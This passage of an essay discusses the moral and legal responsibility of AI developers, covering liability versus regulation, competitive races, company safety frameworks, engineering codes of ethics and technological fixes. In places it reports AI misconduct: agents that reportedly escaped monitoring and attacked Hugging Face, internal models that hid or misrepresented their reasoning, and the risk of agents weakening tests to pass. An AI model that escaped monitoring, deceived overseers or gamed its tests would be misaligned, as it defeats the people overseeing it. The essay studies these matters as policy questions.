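The argument from legitimacy also depends on there being a public decision to respect. The FDA decided that Medtronic's catheter was safe enough to sell, but the laws of Illinois, California and New York don't require any official to decide whether a particular AI model is safe enough. They require large developers to define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer covered by these laws is therefore already deciding how much risk the public should bear, and can't say that it has no right to do so.

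A company's claim that it is only obeying the public's judgement is even weaker if it helped to write the rule. Companies are entitled to lobby, and OpenAI supported the stricter SB 315 as well as SB 3444. But a company that persuades legislators to require very little can't reasonably cite the resulting law as proof of what the public wants.

AI executives have accepted that they owe more than obedience to the law. In September 2026 a group of them signed a commitment at the White House that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding". The commitment doesn't specify how much care is enough, but it would make little sense if obeying the law were enough.

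### Shavell's comparison of rules and lawsuits

The economist Steven Shavell asked when each approach prevents harm more effectively in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared regulation, which sets requirements before anything goes wrong, with liability, which makes a company careful because it may have to pay afterwards. His answer depends on four things:

- *Knowledge.* If a company knows more than the regulator about its risks and how to reduce them, liability works better, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company.
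- *Ability to pay.* If the harm could exceed everything the company owns, regulation works better, because the company has little reason to worry about losses beyond that point.
- *The chance of a lawsuit.* If victims may never find out who harmed them, or may be unable to prove it, regulation works better.
- *Administrative cost.* Liability is often cheaper, because courts do their work only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

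A company's ability to pay and its chance of being sued affect how much it will spend on safety. Suppose that if it spends *x*, an accident has probability *p(x)* and would do harm *h*. Society is best served by the spending that minimises the total expected cost, *x + p(x)h*. But a company that owns only *a*, which is less than *h*, and would lose a lawsuit over the accident with probability *q* will try to minimise *x + q p(x)a*.

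Suppose a company worth $20 billion could cause a disaster costing $100 billion, and would have an even chance of escaping liability. A safety measure that lowers the probability of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point saves society an expected $100 million but saves the company only $10 million. If the measure costs $50 million, it is worth the money to society, but a company guided only by its own costs would refuse it, though a regulator could require it.

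Liability works worst for the largest disasters, which gives some support to the defenders of SB 3444. But the bill's liability shield for property damage begins at $1 billion, and a wealthy developer could pay for an accident of that size. And Shavell's analysis supports regulation that makes companies take precautions, which publishing a protocol does not guarantee.

For advanced AI, the four factors do not all favour the same approach. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. Regulation is favoured by two other facts: some possible harms are too large for any company to pay for, and it may be hard to prove that a model contributed to a particular attack. Shavell thought that society should use liability and regulation together when neither works well alone. Regulation forces every company to take at least some care, even one that could never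 pay for the damage, while liability gives companies a reason to do more when they know that their risks are unusually high.

Suppose a rule requires 100 hours of safety testing, but one developer knows that its model has unusual abilities and needs 300. If meeting the rule protected the developer from every lawsuit, it would have no financial reason to do the other 200 hours. Shavell therefore argued against making compliance a complete defence. In a related 1984 paper, he showed that a regulator should set a lower standard when companies can also be held liable, because liability gives riskier companies a reason to exceed it.

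Shavell's argument is about incentives, so it doesn't prove that the developer has a moral duty to do the extra testing. But the moral case also depends on what the developer knows, namely that the people who wrote the rule did not have a model like this one in mind.

### Proposals in Congress

No federal law sets a general standard of care for AI developers, but members of Congress proposed several in the autumn of 2026. Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report published in Ya Libnan. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". The negotiators were also considering giving federal courts a role in blocking unsafe models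 and banning states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

A federal duty of care could therefore have replaced parts of the state laws as well as adding to them. In mid-September Trump suggested that such a bill was unnecessary, saying existing powers were adequate. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold that there was still no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

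Two days later Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to 葉, an operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

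SB 3444 would have protected careless developers as long as they were not reckless, but the Hawley-Murphy bill could expose them to criminal charges. Such charges may be too harsh for a small firm that misjudged what its agent could do. Ohm told the Senate hearing that criminal law has a place but often requires proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead, which would make developers pay damages without proof of fault, according to Roll Call.

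Other bills would make it easier for victims to sue. An earlier one from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin would treat AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims over them (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). In October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That could matter to people who never used a model but were harmed by someone else's use of one.

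None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes AI bills still in committee while members prepared for the new Congress in January. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

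## Whether competition moves the duty from companies to governments

Congress has set no general standard of care for AI developers, so each company still decides how long to test a model before releasing it. Many employees of these companies say competition limits that choice. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow that progress.

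A company can use the same pressure as a defence, saying that if it holds back alone, it only loses ground to less careful rivals, so it is up to governments to impose restraint. Two arguments can support this claim. The *replaceability* argument is that a rival will build the dangerous model if this company doesn't, so the harm happens anyway and the company's restraint achieves nothing. The *collective action* argument is that every company would prefer that all of them hold back, but holding back alone would hurt a company badly, even though it would help other people.

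### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth $10 billion. Each can hold back to do more safety work, or race. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one races, it takes $8 billion and leaves $2 billion. An accident would hurt both, because customers would lose trust in the whole industry. The expected loss to each company is zero if both hold back, $2 billion if one races and $4 billion if both race. Subtracting these losses gives the following results, in billions of dollars:

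| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 6 |
| A races | A 6, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Company A earns $1 billion more by racing, whatever company B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and earn $1 billion each, though they would have earned $5 billion each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each company still gains by breaking its promise.

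A binding rule changes the payoffs. If any company that races must pay a $2 billion fine, A earns $4 billion instead of $6 billion by racing alone, and loses $1 billion instead of earning $1 billion when both race. Each company now does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so both hold back and earn $5 billion each. Any fine above $1 billion would work if the regulator always caught offenders. If it caught only one in four, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. The state laws' maximum fines of $1 million to $3 million would make no difference here.

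In this example, A's restraint halves the expected loss from an accident even when B races. If A were fully replaceable, another company would race in its place and the expected loss would not fall.

The table also leaves out losses to the public. Suppose the public can expect to lose $20 billion if one company races and $40 billion if both do. If B is racing, A can spare the public $20 billion by holding back, at a cost to itself of $1 billion. The collective action argument explains why a company that cares only about its profits won't do this, but it doesn't show that the company has a right to refuse. The argument is a better excuse when holding back costs more, for example if it would put A out of business.

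Companies can cooperate more easily when they expect accidents to be worse. If each company expected to lose $4 billion from accidents when one races and $6 billion when both do, A would earn $4 billion by racing alone and $5 billion if both held back. Each company would then hold back if it was confident that the other would, so good evidence of the other's conduct might make a fine unnecessary. Executives who believe that a reckless race could end in catastrophe for everyone, including themselves, are closer to this situation than to the one in the table.

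### Glover's bandits

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and says that somebody else would do it if he refused. Glover also considers the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter, and tests it with a story about bandits.

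A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans and eats them all. The following week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, because nobody notices the loss of one bean.

Glover replies that small differences add up. If it takes a hundred such acts to make a noticeable difference, each act causes a hundredth of the harm. Each bandit takes a hundredth of a lunch from a hundred people, so he still takes a whole lunch, as he did the week before. This is a good answer to a company that releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last one and says the step was too small to matter.

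Thompson's test is not a complete answer to replaceability. Because it sets aside what a replacement would have done, it counts a bandit who eats the villagers' beans as a cause of their hunger even if another bandit was waiting to take them. But it doesn't show that refusing would have fed anyone, since the villagers could eat the beans he left only if no other bandit took them.

A better reply is that AI companies are seldom fully replaceable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If the nearest rival is four months behind, the leader could delay a danger by up to four months by holding back, which would give others time to prepare. The leader also affects how fast its rivals go. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace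 the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "accelerates the field".

Amodei also describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt Anthropic's safety practices because these attract recruits and customers. He says Anthropic set out to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. A company that believes this can't also say that its choices make no difference.

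### How far company policies depend on rivals

Anthropic makes a different claim, that holding back alone could do harm. It reasons that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to PC Gamer, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

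Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping up its protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It makes two conditional promises to delay its most capable models, roughly those that can automate AI research:

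- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained these risks, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, the situation the collective action argument describes. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must both approve. Anthropic must also explain what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

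OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to putting safeguards in place before it releases a model with "High" capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and also during development if the capabilities are "Critical". But OpenAI may lower these requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released such a system without comparable safeguards. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

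OpenAI was still applying this framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By then it was already revising the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

On paper, OpenAI's safeguards depend less on its rivals than Anthropic's do. OpenAI can relax a commitment it has already made if a rival is careless, while Anthropic, since February 2026, no longer makes its most demanding commitments unconditionally. However, OpenAI's safeguards could become much weaker, since it takes very little to be more protective than a company with no safeguards. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is a version of the replaceability argument, because it lets the company relax its safeguards only if the danger would be about as great anyway. OpenAI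 makes that judgement itself and has a commercial interest in the answer.

### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model without waiting for its rivals. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, he says the company moved it back by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

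The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic continued its other research during the delay.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei wants Congress to require, would delay it by 126 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only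 slightly worse.

Some critics find this restraint absurdly small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it needs to stop the car.

The estimates measure how much time the six-week delay gained, but gaining time was not its main purpose. If better security stops somebody from stealing the model's weights, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. But if the aim is to give governments time to prepare, two or three days are almost useless, and in that respect the estimates support the collective action argument. The delay itself counts against part of that argument, because a leading company decided it could wait six weeks without any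 promise from its rivals, in a race it describes as close.

### The suit over an alleged agreement

If competition keeps companies from holding back alone, they could agree to do it together. American antitrust law makes this risky, because an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly can look like a cartel. On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California.

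*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the companies coordinated largely on 12 September. That day, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

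The plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Their position would leave each company to hold back alone, which, according to the collective action argument, it can't do without falling behind its competitors. The suit may fail, since competitors don't break antitrust law by independently reaching the same decision, and the court may find that four executives praising an idea in public is not an agreement. Even so, the threat of such suits gives company lawyers a reason to discourage safety talks between companies.

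Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. That is a much smaller request than asking it to impose restraint. A government could allow companies to discuss specified safety measures and let them decide what to do.

### The lead over China

A rule made in Washington would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a law that stopped American companies for two years could give China the lead. The two countries would then face the same problem as the two companies, but with no government above them to impose a fine.

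Lifland replies that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China proves determined to race regardless, American companies should resume, as slowly as they can without losing. He thinks a deal with China is probably necessary anyway, because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead could last.

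The weakness of this plan is that a pause uses up the lead while the talks go on, and China might gain by drawing them out. But competition with China justifies less than those who cite it often suggest. It limits how long American companies can slow down together, but even a six-month lead would allow them much more than two or three days. It also gives companies no reason to neglect security, since a model that Chinese spies can steal gives America no lead. Amodei himself wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

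### What a company still owes

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people need not keep their promises where nobody else does, because they would only make themselves prey to others. But he thought they must still want peace and seek it wherever they can hope to get it. A company that says restraint is up to governments should likewise want governments to impose it, and should help them do so.

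At the least, a company that says it is waiting for rules shouldn't lobby against them. In the table, a binding rule raises each company's earnings from $1 billion to $5 billion, so a company in that position should welcome one. It may oppose a particular rule because it thinks the rule is bad, but then it should propose another that would constrain it as much.

The companies' records on regulation are mixed. OpenAI supported both the Illinois liability shield and the state's stricter law. In an essay quoted by Lifland, Amodei says the government should be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have displaced so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing no bill.

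Companies that want a common rule also need to disclose what they know. Legislators can't write rules for dangers they haven't heard about, and careful companies can't reassure each other if they keep their precautions secret. Anthropic's conditional promises require evidence about its competitors' models or precautions. If those competitors don't share this information, the promises may never take effect, even if every company is being careful.

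Competition doesn't excuse a company from restraint that would barely set it back. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted new monitoring that, according to Constantin, adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, so it could evidently afford a fairly expensive safeguard. Many other safeguards are far cheaper. California alleges that for weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If that is true, pressure from rivals is a poor excuse, because investigating the signs would hardly have made OpenAI fall behind.

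## What codes of ethics can and cannot do

An engineer who refuses unsafe work has the same problem as a company that slows down alone, because her employer can give the job to somebody less careful. Professions have tried to solve this with codes of ethics, written rules that members should follow whoever employs them.

The first American engineering codes did little for the public. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told its members that their first professional obligation was to protect the interests of their client or employer. As Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992) explain in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, critics objected almost at once, and later codes told engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public". Two of the largest associations in computing, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics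 Engineers (IEEE), also have codes, and the ACM last updated its code in 2018.

Defenders of codes of ethics claim that a code can guide members of a profession who are unsure what to do. They say it can also bind members together, so that each can expect the others to keep the same rules. Finally, they say it can give a member grounds to refuse an order, because she can say that her profession forbids it and not just that she dislikes it.

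### Ladd's objection

The philosopher John Ladd thought the idea of a code of ethics was confused. He argued that ethical conduct requires people to use their own judgement, so anyone who draws up principles and imposes them on others is making rules rather than doing ethics. *What Are Codes of Ethics For?* (Lichtenberg, 1996) quotes his claim that imposing principles in this way "contradicts the notion of ethics itself".

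Ladd is right that nobody can hand their judgement over to a code. An engineer who approves a dangerous release because no rule forbade it has not thought about it enough. But Lichtenberg replies that Ladd's objection depends heavily on the word "ethics", and that calling the document a code of conduct would change little. People often care more about what others do than about why they do it, which is why nobody objects that laws against murder limit a murderer's autonomy. A code also doesn't require blind obedience, because a member can think about a rule, decide that it is wrong, and openly refuse to follow it.

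Lichtenberg also thinks a code can improve people's judgement by making them describe their own conduct honestly. The American Medical Association once condemned "sexual misconduct" without defining it, so a doctor could assume that whatever he was doing didn't count. A later version defined any sexual contact during the doctor-patient relationship as misconduct, which a doctor would find much harder to overlook. An engineer can easily believe she is avoiding harm, but she would find it harder to overlook a rule against approving a model that had evaded its monitors.

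### The night before the Challenger launch

Michael Davis, a philosopher of engineering, defends codes of ethics mainly because they benefit the people who follow them. His example is Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets.

On 27 January 1986 Lund advised against launching the shuttle Challenger the next morning, and his engineers all agreed. The temperature at lift-off would be close to freezing. The O-rings that sealed the segments of the boosters had eroded on earlier flights, worst on the coldest, and Thiokol had done almost no tests below 40°F (about 4°C). The Space Center wanted to launch but would not do so without Thiokol's approval. Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, then asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind. The next morning an O-ring failed and the shuttle exploded, killing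 all seven people on board.

Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that if engineers did not generally put public safety first, an engineer who objected to a dangerous job could only do so personally. Her employer could treat her qualms as a defect, much like a tendency to make mistakes, and replace her with someone who had none. If engineers generally put safety first, her replacement would object too, so she has less to fear from refusing. Luegenbiehl and Davis therefore call a code of ethics a "contract between professionals".

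On this view, Lund let down the engineers who had made it possible to say no. He could have cited his job or Thiokol's contract as an excuse, but accepting such excuses from other engineers would have defeated the purpose of the code. Davis, in *ethics and engineering*, adds that engineers can't excuse themselves by saying they never promised to follow the code, because anyone who claims to be an engineer is already committed to it. That argument is less convincing for AI, since many people who build models come from other disciplines and may never claim to be engineers.

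Davis has a good answer to Ladd. Lund's judgement was sound until his boss pressured him, and a shared rule might have helped him keep to it. But the contract carries no penalty for breaking it, so each engineer may still gain by giving way while others hold firm. Luegenbiehl and Davis admit that associations rarely enforce their codes, and that a code engineers did not generally follow would be a "dead letter". They think engineers did generally follow their code in 1986, because Lund's engineers had recommended just what it required.

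### An experiment with the ACM code

A code can guide people only if it affects what they decide. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the ACM's code does so in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined starting a job as lead developer at a fictional company and then responded to 11 short scenarios, most based on dilemmas posted on a programming forum. In one, the developer could copy company code to a personal drive to work on it at home, or stay late at the office.

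The researchers told about half the participants only that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any scenario, among either students or professionals.

However, the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 50 per cent of those who had not, and even this difference was not statistically significant. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work, and they could choose only between two actions or say they were unsure. The control group had also just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment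 compared the code with a simpler reminder rather than with no reminder.

A news story may have had more influence than the code. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars reduced pollution only when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, while students who did not mention it were more willing to. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. But it fits what Nahar and colleagues later found about vivid stories.

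The result is weak evidence against Davis, because the participants answered alone and had no colleagues who might support a refusal. It is also weak evidence about codes that employers enforce. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a meta-analysis of research on professional conduct, which found that codes had no discernible effect unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

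### What medicine has and AI development lacks

When Mittelstadt was writing in 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled the principles of medical ethics. He doubted that such principles would work as well in AI as they had in medicine, citing four differences between the fields. AI development has changed a good deal since then, but all four differences remain.

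Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and Mittelstadt noted that their employers' main duties were to shareholders. The newer state laws on catastrophic risk protect the public, but they impose duties on companies, not on the people who build the models, and they don't oblige anyone to put users first.

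Medicine has rewritten its standards after its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and American research rules of the 1970s followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. Mittelstadt thought that AI development had not had a comparable moment. The Hugging Face attack could turn out to be one, but so far it has led mainly to a lawsuit, proposed laws and changes to OpenAI's policies. It has not yet produced a shared understanding of what a good AI engineer would have done.

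Medicine has review committees and professional boards that apply general principles to particular cases. AI developers had few proven methods for doing this, though many had been proposed. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) mention a review that found 106 tools and methodologies, and argue that there were too many for people to sort through. The leading companies' safety frameworks are real progress here, although each company writes its own.

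AI developers are less accountable to their profession than doctors are. A doctor can lose her licence for serious misconduct, but Mittelstadt found that the ACM and IEEE could at most expel a member, who could then carry on working. Laws governing companies have since become stricter, but much less has changed for individual developers. The ACM's complaints procedure covers only members, and nobody needs to join the ACM or hold a licence to train a frontier model.

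Mittelstadt also worried that professional codes direct attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical businesses. Schiff and colleagues report a similar criticism, that companies try to shift responsibility onto designers so that fewer people examine their business decisions. They themselves prefer the more charitable view that a company contains many people with different motives. Whatever the motive, a company that answers complaints by pointing to its engineers' code of ethics may be passing responsibility to its staff, many of whom have little power to act on it.

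### Ethical rules for coding agents

Developers now also write ethical rules for AI. They give *coding agents*, AI systems that write and change software, standing instructions in configuration files. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) used two language models to search 40,079 of these files, from 8,893 public software projects, for statements that matched Australia's eight AI ethics principles. They found at least one in 39 per cent of the files.

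Many of these instructions are more specific than anything in a professional code. One file limits agents to ten proposed changes a day for each operator, so that human reviewers can keep up. Another includes an instruction not to delete or weaken tests just to make them pass. So Mittelstadt's complaint that principles are too vague to act on doesn't apply to these files.

But the rules mostly concern the people who work on the software. Gao and colleagues analysed 702 samples by hand and found that 57 per cent named developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, while only 20 per cent named end users or society. The 93 files on fairness covered topics such as translation and access for disabled people, and none mentioned discrimination. Of 95 files on accountability, 57 required a person to approve the agent's actions beforehand, but only 15 required anyone to review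 its output.

The figures may overstate how inward-looking developers are. Gao and colleagues counted only the people a file explicitly mentioned, so they would not have counted users protected by a rule against leaking passwords unless the rule named them. Some of the rules may also reflect ordinary good engineering rather than ethics. Still, a maintainer notices immediately when an agent floods her project with bad code, but she may never hear from a stranger whom the finished product treats unfairly. People who write rules from their own experience will tend to miss harms to people they never hear from.

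Gao and colleagues did not test whether the agents obeyed. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises teams to back up written instructions with checks and to record who approved what. That record would help anyone later investigating why a harmful change got through.

### Employees who think a model is unsafe

Codes of ethics are tested much harder when employees believe their own company's best model is dangerous. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. Some insiders thought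 the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood the risks of release also feared executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI replied it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. It also said it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

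Suppose one of these employees belongs to the ACM. Its code obliges her to report any signs of risks that might cause harm. If her leaders do nothing, the ACM says it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", although she should first assess the situation carefully because misguided reports can also do harm. Telling her manager is therefore not always enough, which is consistent with the weak thesis that a duty remains after someone else takes on the task. The IEEE's 2020 code similarly asks members to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public.

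Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* reports that the ACM code also calls for "extraordinary" care with machine learning. Under the code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, developers should reassess them frequently or not deploy it. This is a strong reason not to release a model that its makers cannot control. It is less clear whether a company has "deployed" a model that only its own staff use. The models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, so a rule that applied only to public release would not have covered them.

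Neither code helps the employee much in deciding whether to refuse to work on the model. She may be wrong about the danger, since colleagues who have seen the same tests disagree. But she needs less certainty to refuse than to go public, because a mistaken refusal loses the company some of her time. If she publishes confidential test results and the model proves safe, she may have broken her word and helped a competitor for nothing.

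If her employer punishes her, the codes offer little protection. The ACM could consider a complaint against her manager if he is a member, but it cannot give her back her job. California law does offer some protection, because SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks.

Her colleagues may be able to do more for her. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract that had upset its employees, and Mittelstadt saw some cause for hope in protests there. The case supports Davis's view that refusing is easier when others refuse too, although the Google employees did it without the backing of a licensed profession. A company can replace one researcher who refuses to work on a model, but it would struggle to replace several hundred. Employees risked much less by signing the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* than they would by refusing work, so the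 number of signatures doesn't show how many would support a colleague who refused.

### What would give a code more weight

Lund could have stopped the launch by repeating his objections, because the Space Center needed Thiokol's approval and the Thiokol executive who was ready to sign would do so only if Lund agreed. Few AI employees have that power. Without waiting for AI development to become a profession, an AI company could give named engineers the same power over releases and risky internal uses of a model, and promise not to punish them for using it.

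But Lund gave way even though he had this power, and the wording of the codes may not have helped. They required engineers to protect the "public", which may not have included the astronauts, since they worked for Thiokol's client. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that an engineering code of 1954 would have made his duty clear, because it required engineers to guard against dangers to life on any work they were responsible for. A code for AI developers could be just as direct and forbid an engineer to approve a model if tests showed it deceiving its monitors and nobody had found out why.

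Somebody outside the company would also have to enforce such a rule. Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI. An engineer could then lose her licence for approving an unsafe model, which would give her a good reason to refuse if her boss pressed her to do it. He admitted that this would be difficult because AI developers have varied backgrounds. Licensing only the people who approve releases would be simpler, since they are few and easy to identify. The licence should also cover the managers who can overrule them. Mason was an engineer himself, and under such a rule he would have risked his own licence when he asked Lund to think again.

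## Whether a risk may be left for a later technical fix

When NASA launched Challenger, Thiokol's engineers had been working for months on a better seal for the booster joints, and the shuttle had kept flying in the meantime. Shuttles flew with redesigned joints from 1988, and none of those joints failed, but the redesign came too late for the seven people who died on Challenger. A company that releases an AI model with a known weakness and expects to repair it later is taking a similar risk, and it has to show that it was entitled to take it.

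### Weinberg's technological fix

The best-known account of technological fixes is Alvin Weinberg's *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966). Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, thought social problems were hard to solve because a great many people had to be persuaded to behave differently. A technological fix removes the problem without changing anyone's attitudes, or at least makes it easier to solve. One of his examples was the contraceptive coil, which a woman has to decide on only once, whereas she has to remember the pill every day. He also praised the campaigner Ralph Nader for seeing that safer cars would cut road deaths faster than teaching people to drive carefully.

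In *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, Johnston (2018) reads Weinberg as hinting that engineers could eventually replace social scientists. But Weinberg also wrote that technology would "never replace social engineering", and that fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. Safer cars were an incomplete fix in a way he didn't mention. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger say in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* that engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies for the average male body, and that women died at much higher rates as a result.

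Weinberg also had "little doubt" that within ten to twenty years huge nuclear-powered plants would be turning seawater into fresh water on dry coasts around the world. Large desalination plants were later built, but almost all of them ran on fossil fuels. Even an expert who correctly predicts that a fix is coming can be wrong about what it will be.

Weinberg hoped mainly that technology would "buy time" for society to change. A company that keeps a risky model in use while it waits for a fix doesn't give anyone that time, because the harm could happen during the wait.

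### Vaccines and reading lessons

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson published three rules for telling which problems technology can fix. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

1. The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
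3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

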